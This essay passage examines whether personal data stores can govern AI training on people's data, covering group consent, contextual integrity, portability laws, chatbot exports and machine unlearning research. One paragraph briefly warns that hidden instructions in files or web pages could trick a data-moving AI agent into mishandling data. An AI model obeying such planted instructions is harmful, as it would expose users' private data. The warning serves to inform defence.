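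His standard of understanding is too strict if we take it literally. Most people couldn't question the engineers who designed their car's brakes, but they can still sensibly decide to buy the car because safety rules apply to every model on sale. This supports his four duties, since people can manage with a partial understanding when somebody has already removed the worst options.

Privacy scholars disagree about what follows from people's weak control over their data today. Fenwick and colleagues cite Solove when they call that control "often illusory", but they conclude that people need far more of it, to the point of "dominion" over their data. Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2024) also defends control as a basis for privacy, while conceding that people have little of it against data-driven companies. They have a point, because the failure of settings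 menus designed by companies does not prove that a store run by the user would fail too. But a better store would not give Maria more time to make decisions about her data, or any say over what other people reveal about her.

### Messages, group photos and genomes

A pod has one owner, while many of the files in it concern several people. Someone has to decide whose permission a developer needs.

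Take a group chat with 20 members. Suppose that any one of them can release the whole chat for training, and that each is only 20% likely to agree. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

So the chat will almost certainly reach the developer, although most members would have refused. Now suppose that everyone has to agree, and that each is 90% likely to do so. The probability of release is

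0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The chat would then usually stay out of training, even though nearly everyone was happy to share it. A majority vote would avoid both extremes, but up to nine members could still have their messages sent to a developer against their will.

Some shared data can be divided. In a group photo, software could blur the faces of people who refused. A chat is harder to divide, because removing one member's messages leaves the replies that quote or discuss them. A genome can't be divided between relatives. If Bob inherited from one parent a rare genetic variant that one person in 1,000 carries, the chance that his sister Ann has it too rises from one in 1,000 to about one in two. Deleting everything in Bob's genome that reveals something about Ann would ruin it for his own use.

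Contextual integrity handles shared genetic data better than consent does. Bob surely has the right to let a clinic sequence his genome, and requiring his sister Ann's signature first would be absurd. Under the theory, he could share his genome with the clinic, where the result might even lead to a warning that helps Ann, but his signature would not permit an insurer or an AI developer to use it. The limits would come from the purposes of health care, so nobody would need to decide which sibling owns a shared variant.

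The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen moves further from individual consent. Her relational theory, as summarised in *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026), holds that data practices are part of social relationships and institutions and don't concern only the individual data subject. Viljoen distinguishes a person's relationship with the company that collects their data from the relationships between people who share some feature. Companies value data largely for the second kind of relationship, since a fact about one patient is most useful when it predicts something about other patients.

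Duncan adds that it takes at least two parties to make data. When someone hovers over a film on Netflix, the moment becomes data only because Netflix chose to record it in a form it can compare with millions of other moments. If so, Fenwick and colleagues are wrong to treat data as something a person already has and companies then take.

Choksi and colleagues give an example of harm that individual consent can't prevent. People have used AI image generators to invent influencers with Down syndrome and sell sexual content. This degrades people with Down syndrome whether or not their own photos were in the training data, so opting out of every dataset wouldn't protect them.

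A relational account suggests that groups should decide about such data together, but it's hard to tell which group should decide. Leila is a lupus patient, a sister, an employee and a customer, and those groups may want different things. A group can also override its members. If the lupus patients voted to allow training, Leila might be in the same position as after the company's sale, except that she would have had a vote.

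### Building a setting's norms into a data store

Nissenbaum objects to treating consent as the only condition for sharing information in every context, but she lists it among the theory's possible transmission principles and expects it to keep a strong role once other safeguards exist. In an app that friends use to share holiday photos, for example, the subject's consent could reasonably be the only condition.

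A personal data store could put this into practice by starting with different rules for different settings. Health records might go to the clinicians treating the person and to approved medical studies, but never to advertisers. The person's own assistant might have access to their chats, but the chats would not be available for training. Maria would then decide only about exceptions, so the 400 permissions might shrink to a handful. A developer could still ask for her chats, but the request would visibly depart from the usual rules, giving her a reason to look at it closely.

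Maria's machine-readable policy already names the giver, the recipient, the data, the purpose and the conditions. These cover four of Nissenbaum's parameters and the use that Datta wanted to add. The policy has no field for the subject because it is built on the assumption that people give only data about themselves, which is false for group chats, family photos and genomes. A store could add a field listing the other people in a file and apply stricter rules when anyone is listed, but someone would have to identify those people first.

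Keeping everything in one store also creates a new danger. Nissenbaum wants companies to keep information from different settings apart, even when one company owns it all. A pod that holds Maria's medical letters, bank statements and chats makes it easy for one request to reach all of them. The sample grant in the Personal Data Portability Protocol conflicts with Nissenbaum's theory because it gives an AI agent all of a person's conversations with no end date. Separate folders with separate rules would help, as would requiring the agent to ask again before using a medical letter to answer a question about work.

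Someone must also write the starting rules. If the company providing the store writes them, Hartzog's complaint about choices that suit the designer applies again. A community could write them instead, and Choksi and colleagues tested something close to this with three advocacy organisations for people with dwarfism or vision impairments. Each had collected 400 photos with descriptions to help AI image generators portray its members better. The researchers interviewed the three project leads for about 90 minutes each, ran a webinar on copyright and data governance, and gave them licence clauses they could combine and adapt.

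The organisations added their own terms to standard Creative Commons clauses, specifying permitted uses, restrictions on particular sectors, safeguarding requirements and commitments to respectful portrayal. Individual members could hardly have negotiated such terms alone. But the organisations still worried about how anyone would monitor or enforce them.

Funding contracts also limited the organisations' freedom to set norms. The contracts called for the final datasets to be published openly, so the organisations could choose the conditions of release but do not seem to have had the option of keeping the photos private. The project leads consulted their communities but made the final decisions themselves, and one of the three did not have the disability in question. The study shows that a community organisation can turn its values into usable licence terms, but it is weaker evidence that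 ordinary members would control the result.

### Whose norms apply to AI training

All these replies assume that each setting has norms for a store to copy. Doctors have had centuries to develop rules about confidentiality, but large-scale training on personal data is recent, and people disagree about it even within a single setting.

Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, compiled a million public posts from the social network Bluesky for training AI. Users protested that they had not agreed to this, and he removed the dataset and apologised. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* calls the dataset a violation of community norms even if it broke no law. It explains that AI developers commonly collect whatever they can read in public, while people on open social networks expect others to ask first. Because the users'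 norm was consent, contextual integrity and a simple permission rule would have given the same answer in this case.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks companies would win most such conflicts in court. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), Diamantis imagines a neutral judge trying to apply the theory. Nissenbaum compares a search engine to a library and concludes that search histories should be confidential. Google could reply that its users are customers, or even the product it offers to advertisers. The theory gives the judge no firm way to choose between these descriptions. The judge must then weigh freedom, efficiency, security and other values, which the theory does not rank. In Leila's case, the developer would call the support group a website with terms of service, while its members would call it a room full of patients.

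Diamantis also worries that norms will shift in companies' favor over time. A company that loses a case can change the practice slightly and try again, but if it wins, the practice continues, people get used to it, and it becomes one of the norms that later judges apply. This may already be happening with chatbots, since most of them now train on users' chats by default. In ten years, a developer could argue that every chatbot user expects it.

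Nissenbaum replies that common practice is only the starting point. She acknowledges that norms may exist because they suit the powerful, and relies on the second stage of the analysis to expose this. But that stage is the vaguest part of the theory, and the better-funded side can hire more experts to argue about values. Consent at least gives a judge a clear question. A pod's records can show whether Maria allowed training, but not whether the training served the purposes of the setting her data came from. Diamantis does not claim that consent or any other theory would protect people better overall, so his argument is best taken as a reason to write specific rules, such as a ban on selling support-group posts, rather than leave judges with a general test.

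Surveys can help establish what people expect. In two large studies, published in 2016 and 2017, Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum showed people short descriptions of data practices and varied the details. Nissenbaum reports that people's judgements depended on all five parameters, and that people interpreted a description in different ways if it left one out. A poll that asks only whether people mind "AI training" is therefore likely to give a misleading result, since one person may imagine a hospital and another an advertising company. Diamantis quotes another of their findings, that people considered commercial use of information inappropriate even when they had disclosed it willingly.

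Those studies predate today's chatbots. Choksi and colleagues' 2026 work concerns AI training, and it also suggests that people care about who uses the data and for what. The three organisations wanted AI developers to use their photos, on conditions that depended on the sector and the purpose. But interviews with three project leads don't show what most people would accept. A better test would vary three details of a case like Leila's: whether the developer is a hospital or a chatbot company, whether the result is a research tool or a commercial product, and whether the developer asks clearly or relies on a line in the terms of service. That makes only eight versions, which one survey could easily cover.

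In the meantime, whoever designs a data store has to decide whether it allows AI training by default. Martin and Nissenbaum's finding about commercial use favours refusal, because it means that willingly sharing something with one recipient is poor evidence of agreeing to its reuse by another. Diamantis's argument about time also favours refusal, because a store that allowed training by default would help create an expectation that developers could later cite as the norm.

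## Whether people can move their data out of platforms

A personal data store can apply its rules only to the data in it. Maria Ortiz could set her pod to refuse all AI training, but that setting would not affect the posts, searches and chats that platforms already hold on their own servers. Several laws now give people a right to move such data elsewhere. The better those laws work, the more of her data a pod could govern, and the further it would go toward passing the test of reach.

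### What the law lets people take

Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to data portability. A company must hand over a person's data in a structured, common, machine-readable format, normally within a month. The right applies only to automated processing based on consent or a contract, according to GDPR Local's *Right to Data Portability under GDPR Article 20*. The right covers data that people provided, not what the company inferred from it.

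Under EU guidance, "provided" has a broad meaning. When Maria uses a fitness watch, she types in her weight, the watch records her heart rate, and the company calculates a fitness score. Both the weight and the heart rate count as data she provided, but the company doesn't have to export the score.

This distinction is harder to apply to chatbots. Maria's messages are clearly data she provided. But if the assistant has noted that she writes informally to her cousins and formally to her aunt, the company could argue that the note is an inference, even though it may be what she most wants to take to a new assistant.

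The rule about consent or a contract matters even more for AI training. A developer that scraped a newspaper article about Maria has no contract with her and probably never asked for her consent, so Article 20 gives her no right to take that data from the developer.

Article 20 also lets people have their data sent straight to another service "where technically feasible". Lawmakers added this condition to spare small businesses such as florists, but many organisations have treated it as a loophole since 2018, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Data portability* (2026). The Initiative, a non-profit that builds transfer tools with technology companies, says official guidance from 2016 requires only that the two systems can communicate, the transfer is secure, and the recipient can receive the data. Ordinary file-transfer services can meet these conditions.

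The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is stricter but applies only to a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(9) requires them to give users, and third parties those users choose, continuous, real-time access to the data the users provide or generate. In *Defining Real Time*, Carey, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a wider policy shift from occasional exports to continuous transfers. Continuous access could add each new post to Maria's pod soon after she wrote it, whereas a one-time download would miss everything she posted afterwards.

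The Act has already had some effect. MacRumors' *EU Takes Credit for Apple and Google's Upcoming iPhone-Android Data Transfer Tools* (2025) reports that the European Commission called new tools for moving data between iPhones and Android phones a "direct result of the DMA". The Act could also come to cover AI chatbots, because the Commission is considering whether to designate some AI services as "virtual assistants", according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Our regular regulatory roundup* (2026). In the United States, Utah and South Dakota have passed laws requiring social networks to support direct transfers, and bills in California and Virginia would extend portability to AI conversation histories. India's data protection law contains no portability right.

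### What happened when researchers asked for their data

For *The right to data portability in practice*, Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent 230 portability requests soon after the GDPR took effect. Of these, 172 (75%) succeeded, counting replies that the company held no data. Some files were in formats that did not meet the law's requirements.

Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024) applied a harder test in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries*. They and their assistants requested data from the same 129 online services in 2020, 2021 and 2022. To pass, a service had to send everything the user had actively given it, on time and in a suitable format.

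| Result | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services that passed | 31% | 29% | 33% |
| Successful exports that included observed data, such as locations or heart rates | 64% | 64% | 56% |
| Successful exports that included inferred data | 14% | 23% | 16% |

Only 16% of the services passed every year, and 53% never did. Even these results overstate portability, because a service could pass without exporting any observed data. The sample, which predates ChatGPT, combined Germany's 100 most popular sites with services the testers already used, so it does not represent the whole market.

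Getting data into a new service was harder still. Of 137 services, 70% could not import any data in 2020, and only three of those added an import option over the next two years. If someone had picked two services at random, the chance that one would export properly and the other would accept any import was roughly

0.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.10

and the two might not even have handled the same kind of data. A pod avoids the import half of the problem, since it can store any file. The difficulty returns when an app has to make sense of that file.

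Popular services passed more often and exported more kinds of data, which is surprising if large platforms profit from keeping data to themselves. *Data Portability between Online Services*, an earlier study from the same research group, attributes this to the lack of any system for direct transfers. A large platform risks little by letting users download much of their data if they have almost nowhere to take it. Large platforms might let users export less if pods made switching easy.

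The tests also showed that making exports simple can put data at risk. In 2022, 27 services sent the data to the email address the request came from without checking identity any further. Anyone who had broken into Maria's email account could have collected her data from them.

### Direct transfers in 2026

The Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (March 2026) says that direct transfer "typically remains a work in progress, with few exceptions". One exception is a tool for moving playlists between Apple Music and YouTube Music, but the Initiative's *Reciprocity, and when it matters most* (2025) acknowledges that the tool's value will stay limited until more music services join.

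Some companies already build products that use exported data. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Portability in practice* (2026) describes Helmit, a German app for parents. It imports a child's social media data through tools such as Meta's, and an AI program on the family's own device looks for signs of grooming or bullying. Parents get a warning only if the program finds a threat, so they don't have to read every message. A pod could supply data to the same kind of local AI.

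File formats used to be a major obstacle, but AI can now write the software that translates between them. The Data Transfer Initiative considers trust the biggest barrier today, because a platform has to decide whether the service asking for someone's data is genuine and will protect it. Its *Supporting effective portability under the DMA* (2024) points out that Article 6(9) contains no method for vetting recipients. The Initiative has an interest in this diagnosis, since it runs a registry that does this vetting. *Dismantling the Barriers to Personal Data Portability* (2026), by Borem and the Initiative's chief technology officer, Dusseault, also lists poor usability and incompatible systems as barriers.

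Trust is still a real problem for pods. A small pod provider would be asking platforms to hand over years of private messages, and a platform with commercial reasons to refuse could cite security. An independent registry would make that excuse harder to use.

AI agents might let people get around the platforms when moving their data. Many chatbots can now connect to other services through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic, so a user could tell an agent to copy data from one service to another. The Initiative warns that the agent's provider may then see the data too. If Maria used an agent to copy her messages into her pod, for example, she might give them to another AI company. The Initiative also warns that hidden instructions in a file or web page could trick the agent into mishandling the data.

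### What people can export from AI chatbots

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let consumers download their conversations. The details below come from OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. The University of Michigan's *Google: Export Gemini Chat History* is the source for the format of Gemini's file.

| Chatbot | What the user gets | Limits |
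|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A ZIP file with conversations in JSON, a format that software can read, and a viewer for people | May take seven days; no self-service export from business accounts |
| Claude | Conversations, account data and voice recordings | Leaves out the original files the user uploaded |
| Gemini | An HTML file, which opens in a web browser, with uploads and generated media available too | The user has to find the chats under "My Activity" in Google's export tool |

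Maria could put any of these files in her pod, but the copy would soon be out of date. To update it, she would have to request, download and upload a new file each time, and the download links for ChatGPT and Claude usually expire after 24 hours.

Transferring an AI assistant's memory is even more improvised. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* gives users a prompt that asks their old assistant to list everything it remembers about them, and they paste the answer into Claude. The old assistant writes the list itself, so it could leave something out without the user noticing. Anthropic calls the import experimental, and Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work.

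Google lets users upload their whole chat histories from ChatGPT or Claude to Gemini. *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* states that Google saves these chats in the user's activity and uses that data to improve its services, including by training generative models. A user who has refused to let Anthropic train on their chats may therefore give Google permission to train on the same conversations by moving them to Gemini. Google does not offer the feature in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, where people have some of the strongest portability rights.

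### A copy leaves and the original stays

Portability gives people a copy of their data. Google warns that downloading Gemini activity does not delete it from the company's servers, and Syrmoudis and colleagues note that people can remove their data from a platform only by combining portability with the right to erasure. If Maria exports her Claude chats, saves them in her pod and uploads them to Gemini, there are three copies, and her pod's rules apply only to the one in the pod.

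To move the chats properly, she would have to export them, check the file, delete the originals and refuse training on new conversations. She would need to check the file before deleting anything because, as OpenAI warns, an export cannot restore deleted chats. These steps would not change any model the company had already trained on the chats. Unless she succeeded in deleting the originals or objecting to their use, the company could keep training on them, however strict the rules in her pod.

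Deleting the originals is reasonable if Maria is leaving a chatbot for good. She gives up much more by deleting posts on a social network, because her friends lose them too. Most people who want to stay on Instagram will therefore leave the originals there. The copies in their pods will be a useful archive but won't affect what Meta does.

### Should portability cover training data and model weights?

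The Data Transfer Initiative's *AI & Data Portability* sets out five principles, one of which excludes training data and model weights from portability. People could take the data that relates specifically to them, including anything the company uses to personalise the service, but not the rest of the system. The Initiative treats the governance of training data as "a related but separate issue". Its affiliates include AI companies, which would welcome the exclusion, but the Initiative does not use it to argue for closed services. *The path forward for AI personal data portability*, a post explaining the principles, also argues that AI companies should let people delete their personal data.

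Fenwick and colleagues think the usual idea of portability is far too limited and that portability should be a fundamental freedom. They object that European law treats data as separate from the person, and that the data then moves between companies on the companies' terms. They don't say directly whether the "dominion" they want people to have over their data extends to the weights of models trained on it, but anyone with such control would have good reason to object if a company trained a model on their data without asking.

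For a general model, the Initiative has the better argument. Nobody can separate Maria's influence from everyone else's, so the company could only give her the whole model, which might repeat other people's data. Giving her a copy also wouldn't stop the company from using its own. If she wants a say over the model, she needs a right to refuse or to share in decisions, as the artists' and choirs' advocates proposed.

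The exclusion is harder to defend for a small set of weights that a company has fine-tuned only on Maria's messages. Those weights relate specifically to her and personalise her service, so the Initiative's wording seems to include them. The same goes for her chats once the company has copied them into a training set, because they are still her data.

### Data that could begin in a store

If data starts out in a store, its owner doesn't have to get it back from a platform. An assistant's memory is the best candidate for this. The Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", the software that gives the model its tools, files and memories. Because the memories are not in the model's weights, someone else could store them and supply them as needed. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) propose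 such a store, a hub that every AI app would read from and write to. If such services don't catch on, the paper suggests penalties for companies that lock in their users' memories.

Health readings could also be saved first in a user-held store if the device's maker allowed it. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required makers of connected devices to support direct transfers, so users at least have a way to get their readings out.

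| Data | Could it begin in a store? | Who else receives it |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant's memory | Yes | The company running the model, each time the assistant uses it |
| Health readings | Yes, if the device can write there | Possibly the device's maker |
| Chatbot messages | Yes, if the app saves them there | The company running the model |
| Web searches | Only as the user's own record | The search engine |
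| Posts on someone else's platform | Only as a draft or copy | The platform, and crawlers if the post is public |
| Text that developers have already scraped | No | The developers |

The "yes" answers mean less in light of the last column. As with DIKE-Chat, storing Maria's chats in her pod doesn't keep them from the company that runs the model. Only a model running on her own device, like Helmit's, would keep them private from that company.

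The developers of the protocol behind Bluesky want people to be able to move their posts and followers between servers, so users could choose where their posts are stored. That would make users less dependent on a platform, but it would not have stopped anyone from compiling the dataset of a million Bluesky posts, because crawlers can copy a public post from any server.

### What evidence would decide the matter

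Nobody seems to have repeated the German export tests on today's chatbots. A useful version would ask roughly 100 services, including all the main AI assistants, to send a person's data directly to a pod and keep it up to date for three months. If most did, people could plausibly use their stores to control the newer sources of training data, such as chats and search histories. A pass rate of about a third, as in 2022, would suggest that people can fill their pods only with a lot of manual work, and that few would bother.

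The researchers should then delete the original data, object to training and check whether the company complies. They would need help from a regulator or auditor, because outsiders can't inspect a training set.

Developers could show how much of their training data user-held stores might cover by publishing the shares that come from scraping, licences, platform posts and users' conversations. If scraped text made up 95% of a model's training data, at least that much would stay outside every store even with perfect portability. Developers often use people's conversations for fine-tuning, so the remaining 5% could matter more than its size suggests, and the figures should cover each stage of training separately.

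## Whether permission can be enforced or withdrawn once data has been shared

When Maria Ortiz deleted her pod's access rule in March, the developer could no longer read the chat logs in her pod but kept whatever it had already made from them. If it had copied the logs in December, trained its translation model on them in January and released the model in February, it would still have the copy and the model.

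| What exists in March | Does deleting the rule affect it? |
|---|---|
| Messages Maria writes from now on | Yes, the developer can't read them |
| The developer's copy of her logs, and its backups | No |
| The weights of the translation model | No |
| Versions that other people have compressed or fine-tuned | No |
| A new model trained on the translation model's output | No |

In July 2026 someone asked Solid's stewards how to make sure a company deleted its data after losing access. EDM Association's panel answered that this was "more about digital rights and legal recourse". Maria's policy might let the developer keep her logs for six months, and she would have grounds to sue if it kept them longer. Since nothing technical prevents copying, her evidence would be any records her pod had kept of what the developer received.

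Those records cover only access to the pod, so they could show that the developer downloaded Maria's logs on 9 December, but not whether it still had them a year later or had trained a second model on them. Her contract gives her little protection unless she can detect a breach, and even a developer that wants to honour her withdrawal needs some way to undo the training.

### Training again without the data

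The surest way to remove Maria's chats from the translation model is to retrain it without them. If 10,000 people each supplied 200,000 tokens, the fine-tuning set holds 2 billion tokens, compared with perhaps 10 trillion for pretraining. The cost of training a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so repeating the fine-tuning would cost about 1/5,000 as much as repeating the pretraining. Each month, the developer could discard the fine-tuned weights and fine-tune the pretrained model again without the data of people who had left. Someone whose forum posts were used in pretraining can't expect this, because removing them the same way would mean repeating the pretraining.

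*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method called SISA, meant to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The developer divides the data into "shards", trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' outputs by vote. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held that person's data. The developer also trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each slice, so retraining can restart from the last save made before the withdrawn data was added.

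With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletion requests on a dataset of purchases 4.63 times as fast as full retraining. On SVHN, a set of images of house numbers, it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, it handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 points, although starting from an already trained model cut that loss to about two points.

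Sharding stops saving time once there are more than about three requests per shard. If K requests fall at random on S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

With 20 shards and 60 requests, that comes to 95%, or 19 of the 20 shards. Using more shards would help, but each model would then learn from less text. By the scaling rule that Hoffmann and colleagues measured, a language model trained on a twentieth of the text would have about 2.3 times as much error due to limited data. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that the early exact methods generally fail at the scale of modern models.

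A developer can also keep a single model and replay its training, as Abdullah X (2025) demonstrated in *Unlearning at Scale*. The training software logs the order of the examples, the random seeds and the step sizes, and periodically saves the weights. To delete an example, the developer returns to the last save before that example was used and reruns the rest of the training with a blank in its place. Abdullah X deleted a random 5% of the examples this way on a model with 2.8 billion weights, and the result was bit-for-bit identical to that of a separate run without them.

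No other method removes data from a single model so completely. But a developer must keep these logs from the start, which rules out most existing models, and the tests ran on one processor, while leading developers use thousands. Replay also saves little when many people withdraw. If k deleted examples sit at random points in the run, the earliest comes on average 1/(k + 1) of the way through, so the developer has to repeat

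k/(k + 1)

of the training. One request means repeating half of it on average, nine mean 90%, and 99 mean 99%.

### Changing the weights to suppress the data

Most machine unlearning methods alter the finished weights instead. The simplest method applies the ordinary training rule with the sign reversed:

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · g(t)

Each training step now makes the model less likely to produce Maria's messages, though the steps don't retrace those of the original training. This takes little computing, especially if the developer changes only an adapter, a small add-on to the model. *LUNE* (2025) reports that a method of this kind uses about a tenth as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning.

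Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained without the data. They argue that much of what is now called unlearning only suppresses certain outputs. For example, a model trained on worked mathematics solutions without permission might stop reciting them but still be better at mathematics because of them. Maria's translation model could likewise stop repeating her messages but keep the informal Spanish it had learned from them.

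Suppressed data can also come back. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) created profiles of 400 fictional people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a social insurance number. They fine-tuned two open models until both could reproduce every detail, then applied five unlearning methods to some of the details.

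After one of these unlearning methods, a model produced nonsense when prompted for a postcode, and by the usual measure it had forgotten everything. The researchers then recovered 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by always picking the letter or digit the model rated least likely. This worked because unlearning had made the correct characters the least likely ones. A model retrained without those people's data leaked nothing in the same test.

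Another method taught the model to say it didn't know. When the researchers allowed only answers that could be birth years, the method's forgetting score fell from 82% to 3%. A third method resisted these attacks much better, though traces of the data remained.

The result is serious but limited. The postcode test covered only five people, and the models were deliberately trained to memorise the data. A model trained on Maria's chats only once or twice might not memorise them. The attack also requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which chatbot users usually can't see, though anyone can if the developer has published the weights.

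Developers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, and this alone may undo unlearning. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested seven unlearning methods and found that compression to four bits brought forgotten content back, while compression to eight bits did not. The evidence is mixed, since Hu and colleagues recovered little of the personal data in their tests by compression alone. A newer method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) kept word-for-word repetition low at four bits, but its score for remembered facts from news articles rose by nine points.

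People will also withdraw permission one after another. *BLADE* (2026) reports that the strongest competing method collapsed after four rounds of unlearning on news articles, while its own method remained stable. Four rounds is few for a service with millions of users, and *MLUBench* (2026) describes handling millions of requests as an open problem.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a company could give someone to show that it had carried out a deletion. They scored eleven deletion methods on how well they made a model forget, preserved its other abilities, hid the deletion from outsiders, and produced such evidence. None passed all four tests.

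Their own remedy raises the scores, but the developer has to keep the original model running and use it to draft each answer. Software then rejects the draft if the original model gives it a much higher probability than the unlearned model does. The answers would still come from a model trained on Maria's chats, with a filter on its output. That might be acceptable for the few weeks before the developer next retrains, but calling it withdrawal would be misleading.

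### Computing answers inside the store

If removing data is so hard, it may be better never to hand it over. In *openPDS*, de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues (2014) built a personal data store on this principle, with a mechanism they called SafeAnswers. For example, the developer of a music app that matches songs to someone's activity installs a small program in the store. The program reads the person's location history there and sends back only the name of the next song.

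The researchers tried openPDS in two field studies. One used phones to follow people with mental health diagnoses and a comparison group for a month. The other recorded the behaviour of 70 young parents in and around Trento, in Italy. Participants in the first study rated the importance of being able to delete their data at 4.1 out of 5.

Answers that each reveal little can reveal a lot together. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to find one house in a large city. De Montjoye and colleagues warn that apps could ask too many questions or pool their answers, and suggest blocking suspicious patterns or adding random errors. Finding such attacks no longer takes an expert. *QuerySnout* (Creţu, 2022) used automated search to find sets of questions that exposed private facts at least as well as the best attacks researchers had designed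 by hand.

SafeAnswers protects data by keeping answers small. That would suit an assistant that needs to know whether Maria is free on Tuesday, but not training, where the answer a developer needs is a change to millions or billions of weights.

### Federated learning

Federated learning still sends that large answer. The developer wouldn't get Maria's chats, but the weight changes computed from them can reveal a lot. Many language models contain a table with one row of weights for each token, and the gradient from a message is nonzero only in the rows for the tokens it contains. The coordinator could therefore see which words Maria used just by checking which rows changed. *TRACE* (2026), a paper about rebuilding text from models after unlearning, cites several studies that reconstruct private text from gradients.

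There are two main defences, and they work well together. With the first, participants hide their updates behind random numbers that cancel out. If Maria's number is 3 and Ann's is 5, Maria sends 3 + 40 and Ann sends 5 − 40, and the coordinator learns only that the total is 8. The second is differential privacy, which limits the size of each person's update and adds noise to it, so that

P(result with Maria) ≤ e^ε · P(result without Maria) + δ

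for any result the training could produce. Here δ is a very small allowance for failure. If ε is 0.1, taking part makes no result more than about 11% likelier. If ε is 8, the limit is a factor of nearly 3,000, which promises very little.

A small ε would also make withdrawal less urgent, because Maria's chats would hardly have affected the model. Bourtoule and colleagues reject this as a substitute for deletion because each person's data still has some effect on the model, which couldn't learn otherwise. They are right that this isn't deletion, but someone who mainly fears that a model will repeat her messages might reasonably accept this protection instead.

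Noise distorts an average more in small groups. If each of n participants adds noise of size 1, averaging reduces it to 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 people but 0.26 for the 15 choirs that recorded a dataset for the Serpentine. Perry and colleagues point out that engineers designed federated learning for thousands or millions of devices, whereas in a small creative community each contributor stays recognisable.

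*Toward Trustworthy Personal AI*, by Spadea, Carta and colleagues, combines federated learning and differential privacy with Solid pods. On survey data about Americans' finances, the federated model ranked a person in financial distress above one who wasn't 71.4% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a model trained on the pooled data. The loss is small, but the researchers simulated the pods and ran the tests before connecting the system to Solid. Predicting distress from a survey is also far easier than training a chatbot.

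Withdrawing from their system stops future reading but leaves the model unchanged, in the hands of whoever organised the training.

Some projects aim to remove the organiser too. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes start-ups that had trained models of about 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. The models scored below others of similar size. The approach could allow training on private data that people won't send to a company, but Kryś and colleagues warn that a fully decentralised network might have no off switch. Maria would also have nobody to ask to retrain the model.

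### Secure hardware

Of the remedies here, only sealed hardware lets a developer train on Maria's actual logs, on its own machines, without being able to copy them. The hardware provides a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program running there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Maria's pod could encrypt her logs before sending them and release the decryption key only if the fingerprint matched a training program that an auditor had inspected. The program would fine-tune the model, erase the logs and output only the weights.

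Maria would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the auditor instead of the developer. That is probably an improvement, although security researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips. In a large training run, the protection would also have to cover thousands of processors and the connections between them.

Once the weights leave the protected area, Maria is in the same position as before. The developer could agree to keep them inside too, so that the translation model ran only on sealed chips and stopped working when its permission expired in June. Revoking permission would then stop the model itself. A developer seems unlikely to accept this for its main product, but it might for a model built on hospital records it couldn't get any other way.

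### Models with removable parts

FlexOlmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, makes some withdrawals easy by keeping each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) start with a model trained on public text. Each owner freezes a copy and adds a second set of weights, called an "expert", which they train on their own data without sending the data anywhere. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the developer can later combine the experts without further training.

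A router decides which experts process each token by comparing the token with a short numerical summary it holds of each owner's data. An owner withdraws by having the developer delete their expert and its summary.

The researchers assembled seven datasets to stand in for private ones and tested the combined model on 31 tasks.

| Test | Public model alone | With all seven experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 42.4 | 52.4 |
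| Mathematics | 8.2 | 48.5 |
| Programming | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| News writing | 76.0 | 80.7 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 55.9 | 60.4 |

Removing the news expert lowered the score for news writing and hardly changed the other scores. Some of the gain in the table comes from size and extra training, since the full model has 37 billion weights and the public one has 7 billion. Keeping the data apart also lowers performance. A smaller version of FlexOlmo with three experts averaged 47.8, while a model trained on all the same data together scored 51.5 but used about twice as much computing.

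Experts can still leak their training data. The researchers gave each model the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics set and ten attempts to continue each one. FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly and the mathematics expert's stand-alone version reproduced 1.6%, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. Shi and colleagues advise owners of sensitive data to train with differential privacy. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that the router also reveals some information, because its summary is an average of the owner's private documents, and proposes mixing in public documents to disguise that average.

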